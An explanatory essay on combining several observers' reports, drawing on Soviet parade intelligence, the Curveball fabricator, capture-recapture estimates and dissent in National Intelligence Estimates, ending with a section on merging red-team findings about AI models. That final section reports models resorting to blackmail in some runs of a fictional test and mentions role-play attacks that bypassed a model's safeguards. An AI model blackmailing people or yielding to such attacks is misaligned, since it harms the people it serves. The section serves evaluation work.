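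At a reception after the parade, Marshal Krylov, who commanded the Soviet strategic missile forces, gave a much higher figure of more than 4,000 kilometres, or about 2,200 nautical miles. The order of the parade seemed to support him, since the vehicle came between a missile with a range of 2,200 nautical miles and one with a range of 6,000. But both the claim and the parade order came from Soviet officials, who could easily have used them to exaggerate the missile's range.

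The order was weak evidence of range in any case, since a missile's place in it could change while its range presumably did not. DIA noted that the same Soviet anti-aircraft missile had appeared with other anti-aircraft missiles in May 1964, with a tactical ballistic missile that November, and with tanks and other armoured vehicles in May 1965.

The marshal may still have been closer to the truth than the first analysis. According to David, American analysts eventually classed what was apparently the missile in the container as intermediate-range, which would put its range above 800 nautical miles. Even a source with an obvious motive to exaggerate can have access that all the honest observers lack.

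DIA handled the blind spot well by describing the container and stating that nobody had seen the missile. An entry in a pooled report can do the same: "Tracked vehicle with closed container, about 12 metres long. No observer saw the contents." An editor who shortened this to "tracked vehicle with missile, 12 metres" would be giving the container's length as the missile's. With three observers' initials beside it, the entry would look like a well-confirmed measurement of a missile that none of them had seen.

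A close photograph can reveal that an exhibit is not what it seems. Another missile in the same parade, a three-stage solid-fuel one, had a nose section with a rippled, dented surface and a crimped lower edge. DIA's analysts thought the section was a cover, a mock-up or a decoration. Observers too far away to see the dents would all have reported a warhead section, and their distance would have explained their agreement.

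### The same origin: Curveball

Several reports can also share an error because they all go back to one person. In circular reporting, a claim from a single source reaches an analyst by more than one route, and the analyst mistakes the repetition for confirmation. The claim may come through another country's intelligence service, a newspaper, or someone who quotes the analyst's own earlier report without naming it.

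American intelligence agencies made a related mistake with an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. He was an engineer who came to Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence officers that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans passed his information to DIA, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the *Report to the President* (2005) by a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The commission found that he had supplied virtually all the American intelligence on the mobile factories, and that he was a fabricator.

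If 100 reports contain the same error, the correlation between their errors is 1 and their effective number is 100/(1 + 99), which is 1. This is true even if each report adds its own detail about the equipment, the staff or the buildings. Such details make a story more convincing, but a liar can usually supply them on request, and they don't increase the effective number of reports.

A few other informants seemed to support Curveball. One was an Iraqi defector whom DIA declared a fabricator in May 2002. However, nobody withdrew his earlier report on mobile facilities, so analysts continued to treat it as corroboration. The agencies asserted in their joint estimate of October 2002 that the mobile factories existed.

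American analysts had very little chance to question Curveball. In its 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq, the Senate Intelligence Committee described only one American official who had met him before the war. CIA officers gained direct access to him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and the CIA and DIA then concluded that he had invented his account.

Satellite photographs, an independent record, had earlier pointed to a problem with Curveball's account. He had described how the mobile units entered and left a particular site, but the photographs showed a wall there that would have blocked their way. The commission reports that analysts suggested the wall might be a temporary structure that the Iraqis had put up to deceive them. That could have been true, since the Soviets had staged displays for foreign observers. But if analysts would have taken the absence of a wall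 as support for Curveball and explained its presence as deception, no photograph of the site could have counted against him.

Under the grading scale that ETURWG circulated, none of the nearly 100 reports could count as confirming another. An editor can apply that rule only if each report identifies its origin, at least by a code that stays the same across reports.

### Estimating what nobody reported

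If two observers work independently, the less their lists overlap, the more items both have probably missed. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose A notes $n_A$ of the real items, B notes $n_B$, and $n_{AB}$ items are on both lists. If A and B work independently and all items are equally easy to notice, A should have noted the same share of B's items as of all items. B's list therefore serves as a sample on which to test A:

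$$\frac{n_{AB}}{n_B} = \frac{n_A}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{n_{AB}}.$$

In the running example, A noted 30 real items and B noted 25, including 15 that A also noted. A therefore noted 60 per cent of B's items. If A also noted 60 per cent of all the real items, the total is 30 × 25 / 15 = 50, which is correct. Together A and B noted 40, so both missed ten. C later found four of those, and nobody noted the other six.

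The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If A and B confer and each notes some of the other's items instead of their own, they might still hand in 30 and 25 items but have 20 in common, which lowers the estimated total to 37.5. If they work independently but the person matching the notes overlooks five of the 15 shared items, the overlap appears to be ten and the estimate rises to 75.

| | Shared items | Estimated total | Still to be found, by the estimate | Real items missed by both |
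|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent notes, correct matching | 15 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B conferred | 20 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Five shared items overlooked | 10 | 75 | 30 | 10 |

Conferring does the most harm. A and B have now noted only 35 distinct items and missed 15, but the estimated number missed is only two or three. The lists look nearly complete because the observers influenced each other. Wrongly merging five pairs of different items would also raise the apparent overlap to 20 and give the same estimate of 37.5, so a suspiciously low total can result from either conferring or wrong merges.

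A third observer, C, provides a partial check. A and C have 12 real items in common and B and C have 10, and both pairs give the same estimate of 50. If A and B had conferred while C worked alone, the estimate from A and B would probably have been well below the other two. The editor would then have a reason to ask A and B whether they had talked. But if all three had conferred, the three estimates could agree and all be too low.

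#### How the method has performed

Software engineers adopted the method to decide whether a document was ready for use or needed another inspection. Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*, applied it to reviews at AT&T. They compared the faults that reviewers had found separately and estimated from the overlap how many remained.

Later researchers tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) found that the estimates were generally too low and advised against relying on them with fewer than four inspectors. Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion in a review of ten years of this research. The most successful version of the method allowed for some defects being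 easier to find than others.

The formula gives too low a total because observers who never talk to each other still find the same items easy, and their reports then overlap as much as they would if the list were nearly complete. Suppose that half of the 50 items are easy and half hard, with the same chances of being noted as in the earlier example, 90 and 30 per cent. Two independent observers would each note about 30 items and have about 22.5 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 22.5 = 40, ten too few. Together the observers have noted 37.5 items on average, so by this estimate they have missed two or three, when they have actually missed 12 or 13.

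Chance also matters with such small numbers. Even when all the assumptions hold, the usual formula gives a standard error of about five items for A and B, so the estimate of ten missing items could quite easily have been five or fifteen.

False items inflate this estimate, as they inflated Nielsen and Landauer's. With false items included, A has 34 items, B has 29, and they share 16, so the estimated total is about 62 instead of 50. The false item they share lowers the estimate, because in the formula a larger overlap implies that both observers are thorough.

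A different calculation uses only the share of the *known* items that each person found, and it can greatly overestimate how much a group has found. In *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, Law and Hvannberg tested an online learning platform in four languages, with 17 users whose results they could analyse. They identified 88 problems that were not due to translation. The three users of the English version encountered 21 of these between them, and each encountered 40 per cent of the 21 on average. If 40 per cent were the true rate, three users would encounter 78 per cent of all problems, but these three encountered only 24 per cent of the 88. The calculation leaves out the problems that none of the three encountered, although it should help to estimate how many of those there are.

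The small overlap between the English users' problems was a clear and useful sign that the list was far from complete. On average, any two users had only 9 per cent of their combined problems in common. Of the 88 problems, 41 affected only one of the 17 users, and an eighteenth user might well have run into new ones.

No version of the method can estimate the number of items that no observer could have noted. If the example contained ten more vehicles hidden from all the observers behind a wall, the three lists would be unchanged and the formula would still give 50. A low estimate, such as two missing items, is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete. An estimate of 30 is a good reason to send another observer, once someone has checked the matching.

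### Checks for shared errors

#### Tracing each item to its origin

Every note should include how the observer knows what it says. Suppose three observers at a barracks report a fuel delivery:

| Observer | Note | How the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Fuel truck arrived at 14.00" | Saw a truck, and a guard said it carried fuel |
| B | "Fuel came early in the afternoon" | Heard it from the same guard |
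| C | "Fuel delivery today" | Local radio, which quoted the guard |

Three reports describe the delivery, but they draw on only two original sources. A saw the truck arrive and the guard also reported its arrival, but only the guard said that it carried fuel. The editor should therefore trace each part of an entry separately, and write "truck arrived (one observer, one guard); carried fuel (the same guard only)".

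When a source's identity has to remain secret, the person who holds the name can give the editor a code or confirm that two reports come from different people. The editor also has to pass on any withdrawal. If every entry lists its origins, someone who learns that the guard was lying can find all the entries that depend on him.

#### Varying position and instrument

Three observers in the same stand share the angle, the weather and whatever the host has arranged for them to see. Moving one of them to the other side of the square, or giving one a telephoto lens and another a video camera, should make their errors less alike. The gain can be large. Three observers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Adding seven more of the same kind raises this only to 1.8, while adding one equally precise observer with unrelated errors raises it to 2.3, because the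 average correlation among the four falls to 0.25.

Changing the observers' position or instrument helps only if the old one contributed to the error. A camera on the pavement did not change which bombers flew over Moscow, and a photograph from across the street would still have shown a closed container. Before choosing a new position or instrument, the editor should ask what could have misled every observer at once and whether the change would remove it.

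Different positions also distort the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose 20 of the 50 items are visible only from the north side, 20 only from the south, and 10 from both. A stands in the north and notes 60 per cent of what is visible there, which is 18 items. B stands in the south and notes half, or 15. Their lists share only three items, mostly because of where they stand rather than carelessness, so the formula gives 90 items instead of 50.

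The formula works for the ten items that both observers could see. A noted six of them, B noted five, and three were in both reports, which gives the correct total of ten. The formula gives no estimate for the other 40 items, because only one observer could see each of them. If there are enough people, it therefore helps to put two on each side, so that the two reports from each side can be compared and the two sides together cover more.

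#### Seeking a record made by other means

The strongest check is a record that is independent of the observers' senses, their position and the people they are watching, and it is usually worth more effort to obtain than another witness. U-2 photographs of the bases provided this check for the BISON bombers, and German loss records provided it for the gunners' claims over Lille. For a report on a barracks, the water company's consumption figures or a commercial satellite image could do the same.

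The editor should write down beforehand what the record would look like if the entry were false. In Curveball's case, someone could have noted that a wall across the entrance would mean the trucks did not use it. The wall would then have been harder to explain away. The analysts could still have argued that the wall was temporary, but they would have had to look for evidence of that, for example in photographs from other dates.

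The second record has gaps of its own, so the editor also has to know what it covers. When a U-2 flew over Moscow on 5 July 1956, clouds hid most of the city, so an object missing from the photographs may still have been there under the clouds.

Even when the other record covers only part of the event, it can help the editor judge the observers' notes on the rest. Suppose a camera filmed everything at one gate and recorded ten vehicles. If A, B and C together noted nine of them, the editor has some reason to trust their notes on the other gates. If instead all three missed the same four motorcycles, they probably missed motorcycles elsewhere, and the report should warn the reader.

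When no other record exists, as is often the case, the entry should state what the observers had in common so that readers don't mistake three observers' initials for three independent confirmations. For example, it might read, "Radar van at the north gate. Three observers, all in the same stand, about 80 metres away. Nobody saw it operating." Readers who later learn that the host used plywood models will know which entries to doubt.

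## Drafting, review and dissent in joint intelligence reports

Once the observers have agreed which entries to keep, someone has to turn the list into a text that all of them will sign, and this can take much longer than the observing. In October 1945 an eleven-man delegation from the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), an American trade union federation, visited the Soviet Union for eight days. According to TIME, they then needed 150 days to agree on a report.

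The eleven American delegates had quarrelled since the journey out. One admirer of the Soviet Union complained about the cold shaving water in their Paris hotel, but in Moscow he treated the same complaint as sabotage. Their published report was mostly sympathetic, with some reservations about Soviet mass production, living standards and the shortage of consumer goods. British trade unionists who had visited in the same year doubted that workers could always rely on a workers' government to protect their interests, and TIME found no such doubt in the American report. The magazine plainly disliked the delegation, and the British doubts don't prove that any of the Americans shared them. But the joint text doesn't show whether a sceptic among them gave way during those five months or whether there was none.

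American intelligence agencies have a better documented procedure for agreeing on a text. They use it for National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes as their most formal assessments of a national security question. An estimate merges judgments as well as observations, so only some of the agencies' rules suit observers' reports.

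### From terms of reference to approval

In *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*, Kent (1976) describes how the procedure worked between 1950 and 1967, when he served in the CIA's Office of National Estimates, mostly as its head.

The office began by writing terms of reference, which set out the subject, the period and the questions that mattered most to whoever had asked for the estimate, whether or not anyone could answer them. Collectors also learned from them what to look for, and the military services sometimes sent their attachés new instructions as a result.

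Each agency then wrote a contribution on its own field, such as politics for the State Department and ground forces for the Army. The CIA office combined the contributions into one draft, which it tried to keep short by leaving out any fact that an important argument didn't need. Some contributors grew tired of writing long papers only to find small fragments of them in the finished estimate.

Representatives of the agencies next met the office's senior members, the Board of National Estimates, and went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The best representatives brought sheets on which they had crossed out the wording they disliked and written a replacement. The worst objected that a paragraph made them uncomfortable but could not explain why. The chairman tried to settle small points on the spot and, when a representative seriously disagreed, to get a clear statement of the disagreement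 and move on.

Finally, the heads of the agencies met under the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and was also responsible for national intelligence as a whole. They approved the text or attached a dissent.

An average estimate took six to eight weeks, and the big papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. For the fastest, an estimate of Soviet intentions during the Suez crisis of November 1956, one officer wrote the draft in about 30 minutes, and the agency heads discussed it until almost midnight. Kent thought hasty papers were often badly written because nobody had time to work out exactly where people disagreed.

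*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes a similar procedure for the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, for which the National Intelligence Council was by then responsible. The agencies' representatives still went over the draft line by line, in several rounds that each lasted several days.

### Who answers for the text

On 20 October 1950 General Walter Bedell Smith, the new Director of Central Intelligence, met the agency heads and read them a memorandum on who was responsible for national estimates. Under the resulting rule, as Kent explains it, an estimate belonged to the Director. The agency heads could try to persuade him but could not outvote him, even if they all disagreed. He could not make them agree, and they could state their own views in footnotes.

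Before the meeting, a directive of February 1946 had already required reports to note any substantial dissent by a participating agency. Smith made clear that one person was responsible for the main text. He later told the agency heads that, if necessary, he would publish an estimate from which all of them dissented, though he did not want to.

Some representatives took years to accept this. When three agencies agreed with each other but not with the Board, they argued that their majority view belonged in the text and the Board's in a footnote. The Board refused. Kent believed that the estimates depended on the right to dissent. If everyone had needed to agree, he thought, the drafters would have negotiated a controversial estimate down to platitudes, and if the Director had forced his text on the agencies, they would have rebelled.

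The same arrangement suits an observers' report. If the editor has the last word on the text, it doesn't need to be vague enough for A, B and C all to accept. Observers who disagree can add a dissent instead of blocking the report.

### What review adds

Representatives corrected plain mistakes, filled gaps and sometimes suggested better wording. Kent thought the process improved many more estimates than it harmed. He had run it for years and gives no count, so this is an interested party's impression, but he describes plausible ways the process could improve an estimate. The three military services often had slightly different information and interpreted it very differently, and a far-fetched argument often collapsed when people from several agencies examined the evidence together.

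Review can also test the sources. After a badly mistaken estimate on Iraq in 2002, the National Intelligence Council required the collecting agencies to formally review any of their sources used in an estimate. Such a check might have caught the report by a known fabricator that seemed to support Curveball. The 2007 estimate on Iran, with 140 pages and 1,500 source notes, was nearly finished when new information arrived. Treverton describes how the team went back over its old assessments, considered whether Iran had planted the new reports, and added an annex of alternative explanations. A separate staff then reviewed the draft.

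A text that all agencies have reviewed also gives them less reason to lobby privately. During a briefing for President Eisenhower on Soviet forces, an Air Force general interrupted to disagree with a finding. Eisenhower asked whether the general's view appeared in a footnote. It didn't, so Eisenhower had the estimate withdrawn and the agencies considered the objection. According to Kent, only the head of Air Force intelligence supported the objection, and it became a footnote.

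### What review can remove

Vague wording can hide how uncertain people are and how much they disagree. In 1951 the Board approved an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent and a colleague asked the Board's members what odds they had in mind, one put the chance of an attack at about 80 per cent, another at about 20, and the rest in between. They could agree on the phrase because each could read a different estimate into it.

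Minority findings can disappear before publication. Carlin headed the Northeast Asia division of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) from 1989 to 2002. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, he writes that analysts are often willing to dissent but their superiors lose their nerve. Some agencies stay silent and hope that INR will object for them. He also suggests that people have changed a text late in the process so that a footnote looked pointless, without settling the dispute. A report without dissenting footnotes is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed.

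Dissents can also serve the dissenter's own interests. In the late 1950s the Air Force dissented from the view that the Soviets would enlarge their BISON bomber force only modestly. Kent found it hard to separate this dissent from the Air Force's wish for many B-52s. The Navy dissented from any hint that North Vietnam could move supplies south along the coast, which American ships were supposed to prevent. Readers need to know who wrote a dissent and what that person stands to gain. Until 1965 the footnotes gave only the dissenter's official title. That year the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, asked who the dissenter in one footnote was, and the Director ordered that names appear from then on.

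The main text has no such names. A drafter who combines several contributions in one sentence breaks the link between each claim and the person who can vouch for it. In the running example, the report has about 47 entries after a successful meeting. Of these, 21 have only one witness, and 17 of the 21 are real. Suppose the drafter writes a sentence that joins three of the 21, picked at random. The chance that all three are real is

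$$\frac{17}{21}\times\frac{16}{20}\times\frac{15}{19}\approx 0.51.$$

So the sentence has about an even chance of containing something false, and unless each item is marked "one observer", the reader has no warning.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

Critics often say that agencies writing a joint text agree only on something bland. John McLaughlin, the deputy head of the CIA, told the staff of the commission on the 11 September attacks that "judgments are watered down in negotiations", according to the Congressional Research Service. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons is a good test of this criticism, because investigators later compared it with the evidence the agencies had held.

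The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons as Congress debated going to war, and the agencies delivered it in four weeks. They stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most believed it was also rebuilding its nuclear programme. The nuclear judgment relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) and the Department of Energy, whose laboratories employ centrifuge specialists, thought they were for ordinary rockets.

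| Question | Position in the main text | Who disagreed | Where the disagreement appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | Yes | State | Separate statement at the end of the key judgments |
| Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Most agencies thought so | State and Energy | State in the same statement, Energy in a parenthesis in the key judgments |
| Was Iraq trying to buy uranium in Africa? | Reported attempts | State | In a passage about the tubes, some 60 pages later |

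The Department of Energy, oddly, rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but still accepted the conclusion. According to an Arms Control Association article, one of the department's analysts told a presidential commission that the department had not wanted to come out before the war and say that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. A count of the agencies in favour therefore included one that had private doubts.

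The Senate committee published its findings in July 2004, after its staff had reviewed more than 45,000 documents and interviewed over 200 people. According to the summary that the Acronym Institute reproduces, the committee unanimously concluded that most of the key judgments either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them, and that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reports that the committee blamed a series of failures, especially in the analysts' methods. Excerpts on OnTheIssues show that the committee also sided with the dissenters. It agreed with the State Department that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case for reconstitution", and it found that the available information indicated the tubes were intended for conventional rockets.

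In 2005 the Silberman-Robb presidential commission called the agencies' work on Iraq "a major intelligence failure". Its *List of Findings and Recommendations* attributes the nuclear misjudgment chiefly to the agencies' failure to understand why Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes. The commission found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but it described an environment that did not encourage scepticism.

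The agencies' main text was too bold for the evidence, so the usual charge that joint reports are watered down does not fit this case well. The process had instead weakened the expression of doubt. A better criticism is that the drafters repeated what most agencies already believed. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, observed that the people who draft an estimate are usually the analysts whose earlier papers it draws on. Their agreement with those papers therefore adds little support for them.

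The dissents could not have corrected the whole estimate either, because footnotes record disagreements and do not protect against errors that every agency shares. No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that judgment was also wrong.

### When readers pass over a dissent

Defenders of the process can reply that the agencies printed their disagreements and readers ignored them. This is partly true. The State Department's statement on the nuclear programme was in the key judgments, the opening summary that busy readers are most likely to see. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, administration officials promoted the centrifuge theory before the war and downplayed the dissents. A White House official told reporters in July 2003 that the President had not read the footnotes in a 90-page document.

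But the drafters had made the dissents easy to miss. Someone who read the passage on African uranium had no reason to look for an objection to it in a discussion of aluminium tubes 60 pages later. Later documents obscured the dissents further. The public version of the estimate, released in October 2002, mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons but did not name their agencies, so its readers could not know that the government's centrifuge experts were among them. The Arms Control Association notes that a CIA analysis that December omitted the State Department's doubts about the uranium.

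The 2007 Iran estimate shows how readers can overlook an important qualification even if nobody disputes it. The agencies stated in its first sentence, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote limited this claim to weapon design and covert uranium work, excluding Iran's declared civilian enrichment, which was the main target of American sanctions policy. The agencies had expected the estimate to stay secret, but the President released the key judgments within a week of its approval. In the uproar, almost everyone missed the footnote. Treverton reports that intelligence officials kept reaffirming the finding for years. He thinks the summary should have opened with a prominent warning about what the estimate did not cover.

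### Ways to keep disagreement visible

#### Footnotes

A footnote lets the report go out despite disagreement and, since 1965, has identified who disagrees. But footnotes are poorly placed and often too short. Carlin writes that many dissenters have room only for "No, not X", without saying what they think is true or why. The Board also kept long footnotes out of the front pages. When one dissenter wanted several hundred words beside the conclusions, the chairman made him shorten the note there and refer readers to the full version in the body. Dissenters otherwise had great freedom, though custom discouraged them from boasting that they had been right before.

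#### Disagreement in the main text

Keith Clark, one of Kent's colleagues, recalled that in the mid-1960s the drafters began to give a judgment and its reasons, admit that it might be wrong, and then explore the less likely possibility. He found this more useful than a single prediction. Readers are less likely to miss a disagreement placed beside the judgment it concerns. But a weak objection may then seem to deserve as much attention as a strong case, so the editor should state the evidence for each.

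Wherever a dissent appears, someone must first approve it. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the Silberman-Robb commission wanted formal procedures for analysts to file dissenting views, but that agency heads would still decide whether to pass them on. An analyst who disagrees with his own agency might therefore file a dissent that no one outside the agency sees.

#### Stated confidence

After the trouble over "a serious possibility", Kent proposed fixed meanings for words of probability. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant about 75, give or take 12. His opponents, whom he called "poets", disliked the loss of freedom. The fixed meanings made it harder for people to agree on a word while disagreeing about the odds.

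Confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability it gives. An observer may think there is a 50 per cent chance that a convoy will leave tonight because he has seen detailed orders with two possible dates, or because he knows nothing about the convoy's plans. He can have high confidence in the figure in the first case but should have very little in the second.

Confidence labels don't help if the people who choose them are overconfident. The 2002 Iraq estimate had such labels too, and the agencies gave high confidence to the claim that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes. The only way to find out whether "high confidence" judgments are reliable is to record them and check how many turn out to be right.

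#### Rival teams

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, allowed outside experts to challenge the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The President's advisory board on intelligence had complained that the estimates understated the Soviet threat. Three outside teams, given the same secret information as the government's analysts, examined Soviet missile accuracy, air defence and strategic aims. The name "Team B" usually refers to the team on strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

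Pipes's team argued that the analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. That assumption was reasonable to question, but the team's own forecasts were poor. The team suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, which left no way for a lack of evidence to count against the theory.

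A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that Team B represented only one segment of opinion. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts and found that the official estimates since 1974 had also exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces. Team B had demanded higher estimates on that question, when lower ones would have been more accurate.

This shows what happens when officials choose a team whose answer they can predict and give it a broad question about intentions, not that rival teams are useless. An editor of observers' notes can organise a fairer contest by giving a second editor the original notes, but not the draft, and asking for a separate merged list. Where the lists differ, the two editors go back to the notes, which can expose wrong merges and dropped items.

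### The written standards and a dissent from 2025

The 2015 version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, which requires analysts to separate information from judgment, also requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and say how a judgment differs from earlier ones. It assigns fixed ranges to probability terms, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95. It also forbids analysts to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. A companion directive requires analysts to cite the reporting behind their analysis.

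Following such rules doesn't guarantee that readers will understand. The Iran estimate put the halt in the weapons programme first partly because it was the biggest change since the previous assessment, and the 2007 version of the standards required drafters to point out changes. Treverton thinks the drafters put this rule ahead of giving readers the context they needed.

The standards do not decide which dissents appear. By law, the National Intelligence Council includes alternative views whenever it considers this appropriate.

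A joint intelligence memorandum of April 2025 on Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, included a partial dissent. The Trump administration was deporting alleged members on the ground that the Venezuelan government directed the gang's activities in the United States. Most agencies judged that it probably did not. The FBI broadly agreed, but its analysts thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies there and in several other countries. The memorandum named the FBI and gave the reporting behind its view.

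After the government released a redacted copy that May, readers could see how far the dissent went. The FBI's claim about some officials was narrower than the administration's claim about the government as a whole. If the text had read only "agencies differ", each side could have claimed the FBI's support.

Later that month the Director of National Intelligence dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy, who were responsible for the clearly worded memorandum. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics said she was punishing analysts for an unwelcome finding. Whatever the reason, analysts elsewhere may now find it safer to write vaguely.

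### Drafting and signing an observers' report

Kent could not remember a dispute between intelligence agencies in which one side lacked information that the other had. The agencies disagreed about what the evidence meant. But an observer who disagrees may have seen something that the others could not. The dissent then contains evidence that nobody else has, so there is more reason to print it, and to do so beside the entry.

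An observer's signature also has to cover less than the whole report. If A, B and C could sign only for what all three had noted, the report would shrink to seven entries. It makes more sense for each observer to sign that the report represents their own notes correctly and includes any objection they made, and for the editor to sign for the text as a whole.

The work can then proceed in this order:

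1. Before the event, the editor writes terms of reference that state the period, the area and the questions the reader wants answered. Observers still note anything else that seems important.
2. The editor drafts the report and puts the entry numbers behind each sentence, so that anyone can return to the original notes.
3. Each observer checks the sentences that rest on his or her notes. An observer who objects has to propose other wording or explain what is wrong.
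4. If they can't agree, the observer writes a short dissent with the reason for it. The editor may ask for clearer wording but may not change the meaning.
5. The editor writes the summary last. The Board learned to do this after it had repeatedly drafted conclusions that no longer matched the finished text. Any entry that reaches the summary takes its dissent with it.

Suppose the editor first writes, "A radar van and a fuel truck were in place and the unit was preparing to leave." After the check, the passage might read:

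| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed | Radar van at the north gate (A and B). Fuel truck behind the barracks (A only; B and C were on the other side of the building). |
| Judgment | A thinks the unit was preparing to leave within a day. |
| Dissent | B disagrees, because most of the drivers went home at 17.00. |

The second version is longer, but it shows that the judgment depends partly on a truck that one person saw. It also includes the drivers, whom the first version left out because they didn't fit its conclusion.

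The editor can look for losses by comparing drafts. In the running example, 21 entries should carry the remark "one observer". If the final version has only ten such remarks, someone has dropped the other eleven entries or made them look better supported than they are. The editor can also check whether words such as "possibly" and "some" have become more frequent. If they have, and nobody has produced new evidence, the group has probably been negotiating rather than correcting.

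A time limit helps too. If two observers still disagree about a sentence after, say, a day, the editor prints both versions with the observers' names. Under such a rule, the CIO delegates could have published their report in November 1945, and readers would have known which of the eleven believed what.

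## Merging red-team findings on AI models

Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developer can find the weaknesses before someone else does. Several people usually test the same system, and someone merges their notes. Unlike the attachés in Moscow, who all watched the same column of vehicles, each red-teamer provokes failures that nobody else may see. Suppose A spends a week testing whether the model will help with fraud, while B asks it questions in Japanese. If only A reports that the model helped write a false invoice, B's notes don't contradict this, because B never asked for an invoice.

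In the running example, the majority rule dropped 19 real items that only one observer had reported. It would do more damage to red-team findings, because testers who divide the work well will rarely report the same failure. The union rule, followed by an attempt to reproduce each failure, suits these findings better. A developer can give a model the same input as often as necessary, whereas an attaché who saw a Soviet missile driven past couldn't have it driven past again to check the report.

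### What nobody tried

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early effort at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers paid 324 people, mostly recruited online, to try to make a model behave badly in conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks.

The attacks were less varied than these totals suggest. About 50 testers carried out about 80 per cent of them. They were paid by the task, and some saved time by reusing a template and changing a word or two. None of the attacks concerned computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff also succeeded by asking the model to play a malicious character, a type of attack that was missing from the collection.

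The running example has 50 real items, so a report can be called 88 per cent complete. A red-team report has no such total, since people can always think of something new to ask. Capture-recapture can't provide one, because testers who try different things have few findings in common, like observers on opposite sides of a square.

The editor can list what the testers tried, including the attempts that produced no failure. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the model did well in Korean or nobody tested it in Korean. Attempts that produced no failure are also the only results that can really contradict another tester's finding. If a second tester gave the model the first tester's exact request 30 times and it refused every time, that is evidence against the first tester's finding, or at least against its being common.

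### How many repeats a finding needs

A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, so the same input can produce a failure on one attempt and a harmless answer on the next. If the failure occurs with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-q)^n$, the same formula as for the chance that every observer misses an item.

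If a failure occurs in 10 per cent of attempts, the chance of not seeing it in five attempts is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. A developer who tries five times without seeing it should therefore not conclude that the tester was wrong.

| How often the failure occurs | Missed by 5 repeats | Missed by 10 repeats | Repeats needed to bring the risk of missing it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of attempts | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
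| 10% of attempts | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% of attempts | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Serious failures can be rare enough for a single tester to miss. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested models in fictional scenarios that offered an opportunity for blackmail. Blackmail occurred in 9 per cent of runs with OpenAI's o3 and in 1 per cent with its smaller o4-mini. Someone who ran the test five times would have had a 62 per cent chance of seeing no blackmail from o3 and a 95 per cent chance of seeing none from o4-mini.

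Success at difficult tasks varies in the same way. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes. In the cybersecurity part, the institutes gave two AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line, ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One agent succeeded on only some of its attempts in 57 per cent of the tasks, and the other did so in 49 per cent.

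Seah and colleagues also found that the uncertainty about the success rate levelled off after about five attempts per task. That rate was an average over 395 attempts, five at each of 79 tasks, so much of the chance variation cancelled out. Repeating a single failure five times gives only five attempts to average, so the result doesn't show that five repeats are enough for a single finding.

The tester's original success should not count towards the failure rate. Someone who tries 200 different requests, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, will on average see two failures. Those two requests will look like weaknesses, although they are no worse than the other 198.

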